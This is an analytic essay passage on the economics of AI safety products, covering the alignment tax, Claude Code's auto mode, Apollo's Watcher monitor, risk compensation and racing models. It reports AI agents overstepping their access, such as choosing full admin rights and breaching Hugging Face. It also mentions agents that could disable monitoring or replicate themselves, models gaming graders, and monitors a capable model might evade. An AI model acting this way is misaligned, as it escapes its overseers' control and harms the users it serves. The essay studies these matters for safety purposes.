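Hobbhahn accepts that if too little carries over, safety products are "an actively bad idea", because the need for revenue will draw a company away from more useful work. A firm that sells safety tests may find that developers pay more for tests of ability or for simulated tasks to train their models on, and customers who buy monitors may prefer to use them to study how capable their agents are. He also worries about motivated reasoning, since a founder can nearly always argue that the more profitable choice will help safety in the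 long run.

One commenter on *The case for AGI safety products* thought founders were wrong to look for the perfect product at the start. Successful startups often change direction at least once, so a founder could build whatever sells, then turn to AGI safety a year later with more money and staff. The first product wouldn't need to transfer to AGI safety, but the founder and the investors would still have to want the second one.

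Hobbhahn thought monitoring was the most obvious product to meet his conditions, because he expected it to transfer well and to attract many kinds of customer. He added that this "has not yet been verified in practice". Apollo was starting to build such a monitor at the time.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra cost or lost performance of making an AI system safe. Researchers often measure only the lost performance. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way of training reasoning models to be safer, defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training:

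tax = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

J(θ₀) and J(θ) are the model's scores before and after the training. If the score falls from 80 to 76, the tax is 4. If it rises to 83, the tax is zero under this definition, though people who talk about a negative alignment tax would call it −3. A negative tax matters commercially because even a developer that doesn't care about safety would want the training.

A related term, alignment windfall, describes an investment that a company expects to raise its profits within about a year and help align much more powerful AI. For example, a company that sells research summaries might break each task into small steps that a person can check. Its customers would get more accurate summaries, and its staff would practice supervising work too complex to judge as a whole.

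The evidence is mixed on whether safety training makes models less capable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. In another experiment, researchers trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples, and the set that made it safer also reduced its general ability more. Better methods reduced these losses but did not quite eliminate them. However, *QA-LIGN* (2025) reports a method of safety training that raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 4.09%, with similar gains on two other tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such work, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that improving one must reduce the other.

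According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if its tax, which includes the difficulty of implementing it, is low. The paper's own method is to add artificial text to the data a model learns from. This method fits into existing training and has only a marginal effect on general ability.

Comparing a model's scores before and after safety training can understate the tax that the training imposes. Suppose $1 million of safety training raises a model's score by 3 points, but the same money would have raised it by 8 if spent on ordinary training. The tax is negative by the usual measure, yet the developer is 5 points behind a rival that started with the same score and spent the money on ordinary training. The developer will choose safety training for commercial reasons only if that is the best use of the money.

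Even when the tax is negative, so that safety work improves the product, improving the product doesn't necessarily make it safer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which tested 32 open models, found that later rounds of training, or copying a large model's abilities into a smaller one, may systematically weaken a model's safeguards. It recommends treating safety as a goal in its own right at those stages. A seller whose customers ask only for a more capable model therefore can't assume that meeting their demand will also make the model safer.

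### A safeguard that also sped up the work

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission before many actions. Users approved 97% of these requests, probably often without reading them closely. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action instead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans.

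Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm and gave them coding work without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also got worse as they tired of the requests, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's performance did not change.

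Users of auto mode on Anthropic's business plans also completed about 25% more pull requests (sets of proposed changes to a program). The gain in speed is less certain than the gain in safety, because these users had chosen auto mode and may have been more productive already. The safety comparison has a weakness too, since testers in an artificial environment have less reason to be careful than programmers working on their own code. But Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found that 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

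Auto mode costs slightly more to run, because the classifier uses extra computing for every action. It still looks like a negative tax overall, since customers get more work done and have fewer accidents. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a similar case, in which confining the agent within set boundaries cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own use.

Some of the actions auto mode prevents resemble the behaviour that worries people about more powerful systems. When a member of Anthropic's staff asked Claude to set up access for reading billing records, it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode detected the mismatch. Nothing suggests that Claude was trying to gain power for itself, but the same check would also stop a model that was.

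### Five products

Premise 6 holds for a product if the improvements its customers pay for would also help reduce extreme risk. Whether they would varies a good deal between products.

| Product | Who pays today | What they want improved | Extreme risk it might reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor for coding agents | Companies whose programmers use agents | Fewer accidents, with little cost or delay | An agent that disables oversight |
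| Interpretability tool | Developers and companies that train scientific models | More accurate models and cheaper corrections | A model with hidden aims |
| Filter for harmful requests | Developers and deployers | Fewer jailbreaks and fewer refusals of innocent requests | Help with biological weapons |
| Detector of false statements | Deployers that automate important work | Fewer factual errors | A model that deceives its overseers |
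| Test for hidden aims | A few developers, with help from donors | Results they can act on before a release | A model with hidden aims |

Coding-agent monitors come closest to what Hobbhahn hoped for. Apollo Research introduced one called Watcher in February in *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026), and its *Announcing Watcher Live* explains how the latest version works. Simple rules approve or reject 55% of an agent's actions outright. A cheap model reviews the rest and sends the suspicious ones, about 6% of all actions, to a stronger model, which decides. Watcher scores each action from 1 to 10 by how much control the user would lose, or has evidently already lost, and the customer chooses the score at which it blocks actions.

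This scale covers both everyday and extreme problems. An agent that needlessly installs an ordinary package scores low, one that overwrites its colleagues' work scores 7, and one that starts an unsupervised copy of itself with broad permissions might score 8. Apollo expects today's failures to be mostly damage to files and data, but thinks that as agents work for longer, the main problem will become agents that have stopped following their user's intentions. A customer who buys Watcher to prevent deletions therefore also pays for a tool that looks for attempts to switch off monitoring.

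In Apollo's tests, Watcher caught 92.9% of high-severity failures and blocked no harmless actions, while adding 3% to 5% to the cost of running the agent. Apollo made these tests by inserting failures into records of real sessions, so they don't show how well Watcher would do against a capable model that was trying to evade it. By default, Watcher also uses a Claude model to make the final decision, even when the agent is Claude Code, though customers can choose a different model. This default works well against accidents, but if a future Claude model had hidden aims, a closely related model might share them.

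Customers' wish to save money could work against reducing extreme risk. Apollo sells a cheaper setting that adds only 1% to 3% to the cost and catches 88.4% of high-severity failures, so it misses about 60% more of them than the more expensive setting. A business worried only about losing an afternoon's work might reasonably choose it. But the lower price could also persuade companies that now monitor nothing to start.

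The evidence of demand is better than when Hobbhahn wrote. In a two-week pilot for Anthropic, Apollo attacked auto mode, and Anthropic used the results to cut the share of attacks that its classifier missed from 12% to 7%. Apollo Research's *Apollo's product vision* (2026) lists a similar pilot with OpenAI in September. But Anthropic has stopped charging for auto mode's extra computing on several plans, so Watcher has to compete with a monitor that many of its potential customers already have. Apollo also admits that buyers find it hard to judge what preventing a bad action is worth. Companies plainly want monitoring, but it isn't yet clear that they will pay an independent seller for it.

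Interpretability fits Hobbhahn's idea of a method that could be applied to many existing problems. Investors valued the interpretability company Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). Goodfire says one of its methods corrects a model's behaviour at about a ninetieth of the cost of having another language model judge the output. It also says that giving a model information about its own internal workings produced about 30% more usable candidates for new materials.

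A cheaper way to find and change what a model has learned would be valuable to someone looking for hidden aims. A method that yields more usable materials would help them only if it also worked on language models and on concepts such as deception. A materials company has no reason to pay for extending the method that far, but a developer worried about its own language models might. How much Goodfire's sales reduce extreme risk therefore depends on which customers it spends its time on.

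Filters address catastrophic misuse, where a person uses a model to do great harm, but not a model with harmful aims of its own. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI improved on the usual approach of training a model either to answer a request or to refuse it. The model receives a reward of *h* × *s* for each answer, where *h* is the answer's helpfulness and *s* is its safety, both between 0 and 1. Detailed instructions for a weapon might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. A general explanation with a safe alternative might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, while a bare refusal receives close to 0.

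The researchers trained two versions of one model that differed only in this respect. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%. Customers wanted fewer pointless refusals, and the new training reduced them without making the model less safe.

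On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, however, the new version was about as safe as the old one and roughly half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. Its unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. Most of the measured gain was therefore in helpfulness to users, which is good evidence for a negative alignment tax but only modest evidence for premise 6. A company would have to want protection against the rare, skilled attacker as well as better service for everyone else. OpenAI also built this improvement into the model, which leaves less for an outside seller of filters to do.

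Detectors of false statements have obvious customers, since inaccuracy is the harm that companies using AI report most often. BlueDot Impact's *AI safety needs startups* suggests selling them to businesses and governments that automate critical work. Whether they help against extreme risk depends on how they work. A detector that compares a model's answers with reliable documents gets better as the documents and the search improve, but it is little use when a model misreports what it has done or why. A detector that examines a model's internal workings might catch deliberate deception, if it could tell when the model was saying something it represented as false. Customers want correct answers and don't much care what caused the errors, so they will tend to buy whichever kind is cheaper. Sellers of these detectors have less commercial reason than sellers of the other four products to do the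 work that matters most for extreme risk.

Tests for hidden aims look for the dangerous behaviour directly, so they don't rely on work on one problem transferring to another, but they have very few customers. Apollo Research (2026) reported fast-growing demand for its evaluations in January. By October it was moving from attacking developers' monitors to embedded evaluations, which bring it closer to the models most likely to be dangerous.

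A better test result does not necessarily mean a safer model. Apollo Research found that the reinforcement learning developers use on their commercial models makes those models more inclined to seek reward. Such a model may behave well in a test because it has inferred what the grader will reward. A developer that needs evidence to support a release date may be satisfied with the good behaviour, but someone worried about extreme risk would want to know the reason for it. The developer's money will improve the test in ways that help reduce extreme risk only if the developer also wants to learn about problems with its model.

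### Customers or funders as a guide

Kat Woods, who advises people on careers in AI safety, thinks founders should try to start a non-profit first. Woods grants that non-profits distort their work to please funders, but says the distortion is small because funders usually want to improve the world too. Customers usually want something that improves their own lives right away, so Woods expects a company that depends on them to drift towards providing that. A company may raise far more money, but in Woods's view moving faster doesn't help if the company is pursuing the wrong goal. Woods accepts that a company may be the only realistic choice when the work is expensive and the few large funders have turned it down.

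BlueDot Impact responds to this kind of worry, though without naming Woods, by arguing that grants also misdirect people. Researchers chase prestigious publications, try to please grantmakers and build up their own organisations. Some spend years on the wrong problem because they have persuaded funders that it matters, and if nobody uses the results, the project fails without anyone noticing. A company finds out sooner because customers stop paying. BlueDot also thinks that drifting from the original mission can be an improvement if the mission was poor.

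On feedback, Woods reasonably replies that customers tell a company whether it has solved their immediate problem, not whether it has made a catastrophe less likely, so the company gets better at making things that sell. But even a superb test for dangerous behaviour achieves little if no developer runs it, and a company that has to sell the test will learn what stops developers from using it.

The earlier numbers show how both could be right. A company that spends $20 million, a tenth of which reduces extreme risk, does $2 million worth of useful work. A non-profit that spends $3 million directly on extreme risk does $1.5 million worth if half of its work carries over to later systems, or $0.9 million worth if there is also only a 60% chance that it picked a worthwhile problem. But the company's figure assumes that a fifth of its work transfers between problems. If only a twentieth does,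 the figure falls to $0.5 million and the non-profit does more.

So far, the two sides have argued mainly from examples. A commenter on *AI safety needs startups* claimed that safety companies almost inevitably end up making things worse. The reply was that Anthropic, which began as a safety company and now speeds up AI development, is the strongest example of this, but that there are too few others to call it a pattern.

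Sellers could provide much better evidence by testing each version of a product on failures that no customer has complained about. A monitor, for example, could be tested against a capable model that knows about it and has instructions to disable it. BlueDot would be right about that product if successive versions got better at stopping this model as well as at preventing accidental deletions, and Woods would be right if they got better only at preventing deletions. Apollo could do this fairly easily because it already sorts its test cases by type of failure, although its headline figure for Watcher combines them. The fall from 12% to 7% in the share of attacks that Anthropic's classifier missed also combines three sets of attacks, only one of which was specifically about safety-related threats.

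To test BlueDot's claim about grants, researchers could list the safety companies and grant-funded projects that began in a given year, then check three years later what each had worked on and whether any developer had changed its practice as a result. They would have to include the ones that had closed, and compare organisations that started with similar aims and budgets. Otherwise a few successful companies would make the market look like a better guide than it is, and a few celebrated research papers would do the same for grants.

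## How a profitable safety product can fail to lower risk

A safety product can work as promised and still fail to lower risk, because people react to it. Customers may use AI more, developers may race faster, and the seller may come to depend on the problem it treats. Some evidence from AI suggests that safeguards go together with heavier use and can hide a model's bad tendencies. The concern about racing rests mostly on theory, and the concern about sellers' motives mostly on evidence from other industries.

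### Safer tools and heavier use

Total harm is use multiplied by the harm per use. If a product cuts failures per use by 40%, total harm falls by 10% when use grows by half (0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9), but rises by 8% when use grows by 80% (0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08). For a product that prevents a fraction *f* of failures, total harm stays the same when use grows by *f*/(1 − *f*), which is two thirds in this example. A product that prevents 90% of failures therefore lowers total harm unless use rises to at least ten times its old level.

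According to Anthropic's figures, serious harm that the user had not asked for was 62% less common in flagged sessions with auto mode than in those with manual approval. Use would have to grow by about 160% to cancel out that reduction, but auto mode's users completed only about 25% more pull requests. As a rough estimate, if use grew by the same 25%, total harm would fall by about half.

However, the number of pull requests probably understates how much use has grown. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented the feature as a way to run longer tasks with fewer interruptions, and the self-driving company Nuro now leaves research agents working overnight, when they can do a lot of damage before anyone notices.

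On the other hand, auto mode adds a safeguard for the many users who had been working without one. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

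A safeguard is more likely to increase total harm where fear of an accident really is holding customers back. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a company that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security:

profit = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

Here α is the amount of AI the company deploys, d is its spending on security, θ is how capable the AI is, and μ is how well the company is organised to use it. The third term is the expected loss from security breaches, and λ is how much damage a breach does. If θ is 4, μ is 5 and λ is 4, the company does best by deploying 2 units of AI, with an expected loss of 8.

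If a containment product cuts λ by 44%, to 2.25, Choi's formula implies that the company will deploy 4 units and that its expected loss will rise to 12. Its profit will also rise, from 2 to 8. If the company bears all the losses, it is better off overall, but if some of them fall on outsiders, the product leaves those people worse off. A much stronger product that cut λ to 0.1 would reduce the expected loss to about 3.4, because the company would already be using nearly as much AI as it profitably could.

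Choi assumes that more capable AI needs wider access to a company's systems, but notes that good access controls can break that link. Choi also cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave their agents more privileges than necessary. Fear of accidents does not seem to restrain those organisations much, so a safeguard would probably expand their use of AI less than it does for the cautious company in the model.

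### What happened with cars and racing drivers

The best-known evidence that safety devices change behaviour comes from cars. Engineering studies implied that American highway deaths would have been 20% higher without legally required safety devices. In *The effects of automobile safety regulation*, Peltzman (1975) argued that drivers' responses had offset virtually all of that benefit. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and non-fatal accidents increased. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect.

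Most later studies of ordinary drivers found a much smaller effect. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), Robertson replaced measures he considered unsuitable and found that regulation had reduced deaths and had not affected pedestrians. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some compensation, but the direct benefit of the devices appeared to far outweigh it. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that wearing seat belts saved lives, though fewer than the government had estimated, and no significant support for compensation. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia), which used 22 more years of data, linked the stricter kind of seat belt law to 5% to 9% fewer deaths among people in vehicles.

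Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. But their sample contained only 32 accidents with even a possible injury, so they could easily have missed a real benefit. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman later called his 1975 paper "a primitive piece of work" and said that critics dispute the size of drivers' response, not the theory.

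Professional racing drivers seem to compensate more. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that changes to Formula One cars between 1963 and 1973 left driver casualties unchanged on average. According to research that Essential Scholars (2023) quotes, a compulsory head-and-neck restraint in NASCAR, an American racing series, almost eliminated serious driver injuries, while accidents per race rose.

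In *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell offers an explanation by comparing a commuter, who gains only a few minutes by driving recklessly, with a racing driver, who may win by going slightly faster. A company that deploys AI agents to write its software is probably more like the commuter, and a developer trying to build the most capable model is more like the racing driver. If so, sellers of safety products should worry about risk compensation more when they sell to developers than when they sell to deployers.

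### Whether monitors make AI more profitable to build

Sales to deployers can still affect developers by increasing their revenue. A commenter on Hobbhahn's *The case for AGI safety products* who was considering building safety monitors worried that the monitors would mainly make AI reliable enough for commercial use. If nobody built them, companies might deploy less AI, and AI would be less profitable to develop. The commenter suggested asking whether a developer that cared about safety only as far as it made money would build the same product.

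Hobbhahn agreed that good monitors would plausibly make some AI applications more capable, because safety problems currently hold them back. He thought monitors were unlikely to advance the most capable models, since developers already have hundreds of employees working on that full-time. He also saw very little harm in programmers at other companies writing code faster, and concluded that the risk was low and the benefits high. The commenter replied that the main danger was financial, because monitors would make developing models more profitable and AI less likely to be a bubble.

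Hobbhahn's answer deals with the technical danger better than with the financial one. On the financial danger, it could be right about one company's monitor but wrong about monitors in general. A single seller makes little difference to developers' income. If its customers spend $200 million a year on agents and the monitor leads them to spend 25% more, developers receive an extra $50 million, which is 0.1% of revenue in a $50 billion industry. But if every customer had such a monitor and responded in the same way, developers would receive an extra $12.5 billion a year, and they could spend some of it on more capable models.

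The commenter's test is also too strict. A developer with purely commercial motives might well have built auto mode, yet auto mode still blocks dangerous commands. The test is better for judging whether a product needs a founder who cares about safety than whether it reduces risk.

### When developers spend a safety gain on speed

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends reducing the alignment tax by improving the performance of safe designs. But a developer with a better design can take the benefit as extra safety or as extra performance.

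Trammell shows with a simple model how this choice could defeat the purpose. A developer chooses how capable a system to deploy, *C*, after others have done an amount of safety work, *S*. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). If there is no catastrophe, the developer's payoff is *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of life without the system. The developer does best by setting *C* to *S* − *k*, unless that is below zero or above the highest level it can reach. With *k* at 1 and a maximum *C* of 3, the results are:

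| Safety work (*S*) | Capability the developer chooses (*C*) | Chance of avoiding a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |

At first, extra safety work leads the developer to deploy something it would otherwise have considered too dangerous. Once the developer is deploying as much as it can, more safety work makes everyone safer because no further deployment offsets it. Trammell compares this with aviation, where nobody would fly if aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes. There would then be fewer crashes, but later improvements made each flight much safer.

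A commenter objected that AI developers show little restraint today, in which case safety work is simply good. Trammell agreed that there is little restraint now but thought there was a good chance this would change as systems become more powerful and dangerous. Developers do hold back occasionally, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they slowed reinforcement learning after the incidents of 2026. If a safety product had reassured them enough to resume sooner, the faster development would have offset some of the product's safety benefit.

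Rivalry makes the temptation stronger. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

A developer uses computing power X_p on performance and X_s on safety. Its performance, *p*, determines its chance of winning the race, and *s* is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster, which would destroy the prize for everyone. α and β measure how quickly more computing power improves performance and safety, θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, and *A* and *B* measure how productive performance work and safety work are.

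Jensen and colleagues vary the price of computing power in a model where developers spend on both safety and performance. They find that when developers are alike, a lower price makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β. Here θ measures how strongly performance adds to risk, while α and β measure the returns on safety and performance spending. If α and β are both 0.5, the cut-off is 1. With θ at 2, a developer that doubles both kinds of spending cuts its odds of avoiding a disaster by 29%, because the added performance raises the risk more than the added safety spending lowers it. With θ at 0.5, the same doubling improves the odds by 19%.

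They do not examine a fall in the price of safety alone, but a product that makes safety work more productive would raise *A*. Suppose two identical developers, with θ at 1 and α and β at 0.5, each have four-to-one odds of avoiding a disaster and would lose only the prize if one occurred. From the model's equations, a 10% rise in *A* improves those odds by about 6%. The developers lose the rest of the gain because they use about 2% less computing power for safety and about 5% more for performance. The product still lowers risk, but by less than its seller would expect from the technical improvement.

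A product can also save a developer computing power in general, as a more efficient way of correcting a model's behaviour might. This saving works like a lower price, so when θ is high it may raise risk, while the rise in *A* lowers risk.

Under other assumptions, rivalry can cancel the whole gain. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Trager and others in which developers choose a point on a trade-off between safety and performance. If fear of a disaster has kept developers well below the highest performance they could reach, a small safety improvement may only encourage them to push performance higher. An improvement lowers risk if they are already at that limit, or if it is large enough to take them there. Modeling Cooperation adds that an improvement is very unlikely to raise total risk, since that would require restrictive assumptions.

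What a product improves may matter as much as how good it is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two developers that face a shared risk of disaster whenever their models get ahead of safety research. If the risk is constant while the models are ahead, two equally advanced developers earn at least as much by keeping pace with safety research as by racing only if

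λ₀ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

In this formula, λ₀ is the yearly risk of disaster from racing, α − β is the yearly growth in profits if both developers race, and *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the developers' top speed. If profits would grow by 20% a year and *g* is 0.5, the cut-off is 10%. At a risk of 12%, the developers do better by keeping pace with safety research, and they then face no risk. A product that cut the risk of racing to 8% would make racing more profitable, raising the yearly risk they face from zero to 8%.

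If a product sped up safety research enough to raise *g* to 0.7, the cut-off would fall to 6%, and the developers would prefer to keep pace even at a risk of 8%. Such a product therefore looks better in this model than a monitor that only makes racing less dangerous. It still does not guarantee restraint, because each developer may race if it expects the other to.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares safety spending with a limit on speed. In its main scenario, three developers racing at full speed have a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all of them raised the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance would fall to 53.6%. If they all followed a common rule on how much computing power to spend on making models more capable, it would fall to 4.1%. Gan takes the 75% from another group's scenario as an assumption, so these figures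 are not predictions. The 21-percentage-point reduction from safety spending would still be an enormous benefit.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. Auditors could get a lot of work from the accord, and their audits might reduce risk, but each developer would still have as much to gain from going faster.

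Competition can help safety as well as harm it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that having more developers shifts resources from safety to speed, but Tsoy finds that competition among deployers generally raises investment in safety. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that rivalry can make firms deploy too early, but that some firms may wait to learn from their rivals' experience. These results are all theoretical. Measuring how much of a safety gain real developers trade for speed would require records of how their release dates and spending changed after they adopted a safeguard.

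### Sellers who profit while the problem lasts

Imagine a firm with 100 customers that each pay $100,000 a year for a monitor that catches one kind of failure. Its researchers discover a change in training that would prevent the failure, and a developer offers $5 million for the discovery. The firm would lose $10 million a year in sales if it accepted, so it has a financial reason to keep the discovery to itself.

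A seller can also gain by exaggerating the danger. In 2015 a former employee of Tiversa, an American cybersecurity company, testified that the company had fabricated evidence that other businesses' files had reached identity thieves, to frighten those businesses into buying its services. Tiversa denied this, but the administrative judge found the former employee more credible. In 2019 the retailer Office Depot and a software supplier paid $35 million to settle allegations by the US Federal Trade Commission about a free computer check-up. The commission said the program reported signs of malicious software whenever a customer ticked a box for a common problem such as a slow computer, and that the companies then sold repairs.

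Some firms lobby to keep a profitable problem in place. Intuit, which sells tax software, campaigned for years to stop the US government from offering free tax filing. In 2002 the tax authority agreed not to offer its own free online service if the industry served many taxpayers for free, and it dropped that promise only in 2019. The nearest example in AI is BSI's request for fixed dates in the European Union's AI Act, which is much milder. An adviser with nothing to gain might have made the same request, since companies of all kinds need to know when a law will apply.

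A safety product can block harmful actions without making an AI model less likely to attempt them. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests that counted both the violations an agent attempted and those that took effect. In the more complex tasks, the model Llama 3.1 attempted a violation 82% of the time but completed one only 41% of the time, because outside controls blocked the other attempts. A customer who counted only the completed violations would think the model half as dangerous as its behaviour suggested. The controls were still useful, but the model might succeed more often where they failed or where it found a way around them.

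A warning also has little effect unless someone acts on it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes monitoring mainly as a way to detect and escalate problems, rather than to reduce risk directly. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points to disasters such as Chernobyl, where parts that worked correctly interacted to cause a failure, and warns against leaving safety to filters and guard models or accepting a model's certificate as a substitute for managing the whole system. These mistakes are possible even when every product works, so they differ from the false assurance that useless products give.

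The best counterargument is that a seller also profits from a good record. Apollo Research helped Anthropic strengthen auto mode, even though auto mode competes with Apollo's own monitor. When Apollo retested auto mode on attacks Anthropic had never seen, it caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Apollo gained a prominent reference, which may be worth more than the sales it lost by improving a rival product.

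The risk of losing its reputation restrains a seller most when its customers can check its claims. Anthropic's engineers could confirm that Apollo's attacks worked, whereas most of Office Depot's customers could not tell whether their computers had malicious software. Warnings about rare catastrophes are also hard to check, so a seller could exaggerate them for years without losing its reputation. The seller's financial interest alone does not show whether its warnings are exaggerated or accurate.

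### Common harms and rare ones

Products for everyday problems may draw people and money away from work on extreme risk. A firm's net effect on that work depends both on how much its staff contribute to it and on what they would have done otherwise. If a firm hires 20 people and a tenth of their work helps against extreme risk, that equals the work of two full-time researchers. This is a net loss of three researchers if five of the 20 would otherwise have done equally useful research on extreme risk full-time, and a net gain of one if only one of them would have. The firm increases the total only if the share of its work that helps is larger than the share of its staff it has drawn away from such research.

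The same thing can happen inside a developer with a fixed safety budget. If customers complain about jailbreaks, a manager may pay for a better filter by cutting a project on hidden aims in AI models. Customers rarely complain about the risk of a future catastrophe, so probably nobody outside the company would notice the cut.

Supporters reply that the number of researchers and the budget can both grow. Another commenter on Hobbhahn's essay argued that successful safety companies train new people, build knowledge within their teams and attract investment to the field. A programmer who joins such a company to work on data leaks may later move to research on extreme risk, which would offset some of the loss.

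There is too little evidence from AI to show which effect is larger. METR's difficulty in hiring suggests that experts on extreme risk are scarce, but its main competitors for staff are AI developers, not firms that sell guardrails. A founder can limit any harm by hiring mostly from ordinary software and security companies, whose employees would probably not have worked on extreme risk anyway.

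## What an investor's money adds and how firms protect their purpose

An investor can own part of a firm that makes AI much safer and still have made no difference, if somebody else would have invested the same amount on the same terms. Premise 7 rules this out by requiring additionality, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without a given investment.

In a 2013 Stanford Social Innovation Review article, Paul Brest and Kelly Born set out a test for what an investor's money adds. They separate the impact of the enterprise, which is the good a firm does that would not have happened without it, from the impact of the investment, which is how much one investor's money increases that good. Suppose a monitor prevents $10 million of harm a year that nothing else would prevent. An investor whose money lets the firm launch six months earlier prevents a one-time $5 million of additional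 harm. If the investor only takes a place that an equally good investor wanted, the investment adds nothing, even though the monitor prevents just as much harm.

### What the firm itself adds

A firm's contribution depends on what developers would have done without it. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* (2026) argues that commercial pressure largely determines how much developers spend on safety, so similar work by outsiders mostly replaces work the developers would have done themselves. This pressure rose in 2026, after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The post concludes that it is now much less useful to fund work that a developer might produce itself within a couple of months. If a developer cut its own safety work by 70 cents for every dollar of outside work, a $1 million project would add only $300,000 to the total.

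The post's second argument is that visible failures alert companies and governments to danger, so a product that prevents small failures may delay the response to large ones. By this reasoning, policy advocacy, ambitious alignment research and ways to verify a treaty add more than commercial safety work, because they don't make warning signs much rarer.

This assumes that people learn from warnings, which they don't always do. Anthropic, for example, had written about the two faults behind its models' break-ins but had not fixed them. The post also limits its argument to the period before AI systems can take over, because after that a failure might be a takeover rather than a warning.

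### When an investor's terms matter

An investor who wants the full market return for the risk offers what any profit-seeking investor would. Brest and Born think such an investor contributes nothing in large public stock markets. Someone who buys Alphabet shares because they admire its safety research usually buys them from another shareholder, so Alphabet receives no money. David Wood replied that public markets are far from perfect, since they favour short-term speculation, and that shareholders can press a company to change. His second point doesn't apply to an investor who buys the shares and then says nothing.

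An investor's money adds more when it comes on terms that other investors won't offer. Brest and Born list six ways investors can help, illustrated here with examples from AI safety.

| What the investor offers | Example |
|---|---|
| Price | A cheap loan to a firm that tests models for hidden aims |
| Pledge | A promise to repay a bank if a new audit firm fails |
| Position | Shares whose owner gets paid after the other investors |
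| Patience | Ten years to develop a product that only a future treaty would require |
| Purpose | Funding that the firm can adapt to its needs, for example by moving it from sales to research |
| Perspicacity | Spotting a good firm that ordinary investors have overlooked |

The first five usually cost the investor some return, which Brest and Born treat as a donation. Suppose someone puts $1 million into a safety firm for eight years and expects 3% a year, when equally risky investments return 12%. That investor gives up about $490,000 in today's money and should ask whether a grant of that size would do more good.

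An investor's best hope of adding something without sacrificing returns is to judge a company more accurately than other investors do. Suppose ordinary investors want to triple their money on average. They think a startup has a 10% chance of returning twenty times their investment, for an average return of only two times, so they decline. An investor who understands the technology better sees that the chance is 20%, expects four times the money and invests. Brest and Born expect such opportunities where information is poor, deals are small, or investors wrongly assume that a good cause can't be profitable. Very young AI safety companies fit this description fairly well.

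But an investor who is wrong about the 20% has unintentionally given money away. A later edition of Brest's book *Money Well Spent*, quoted by ImpactAlpha, says claims to such private information "should be taken with a grain of salt" because so many other investors compete to find it. Brest also told ImpactAlpha that institutions trying to attract more wealth to manage have little reason to measure additionality.

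### The funding dilemma

Someone who wants to invest in AI safety therefore faces a dilemma, because ordinary investors will fund a product anyway if it will clearly make money, and a product that clearly won't needs a subsidy.

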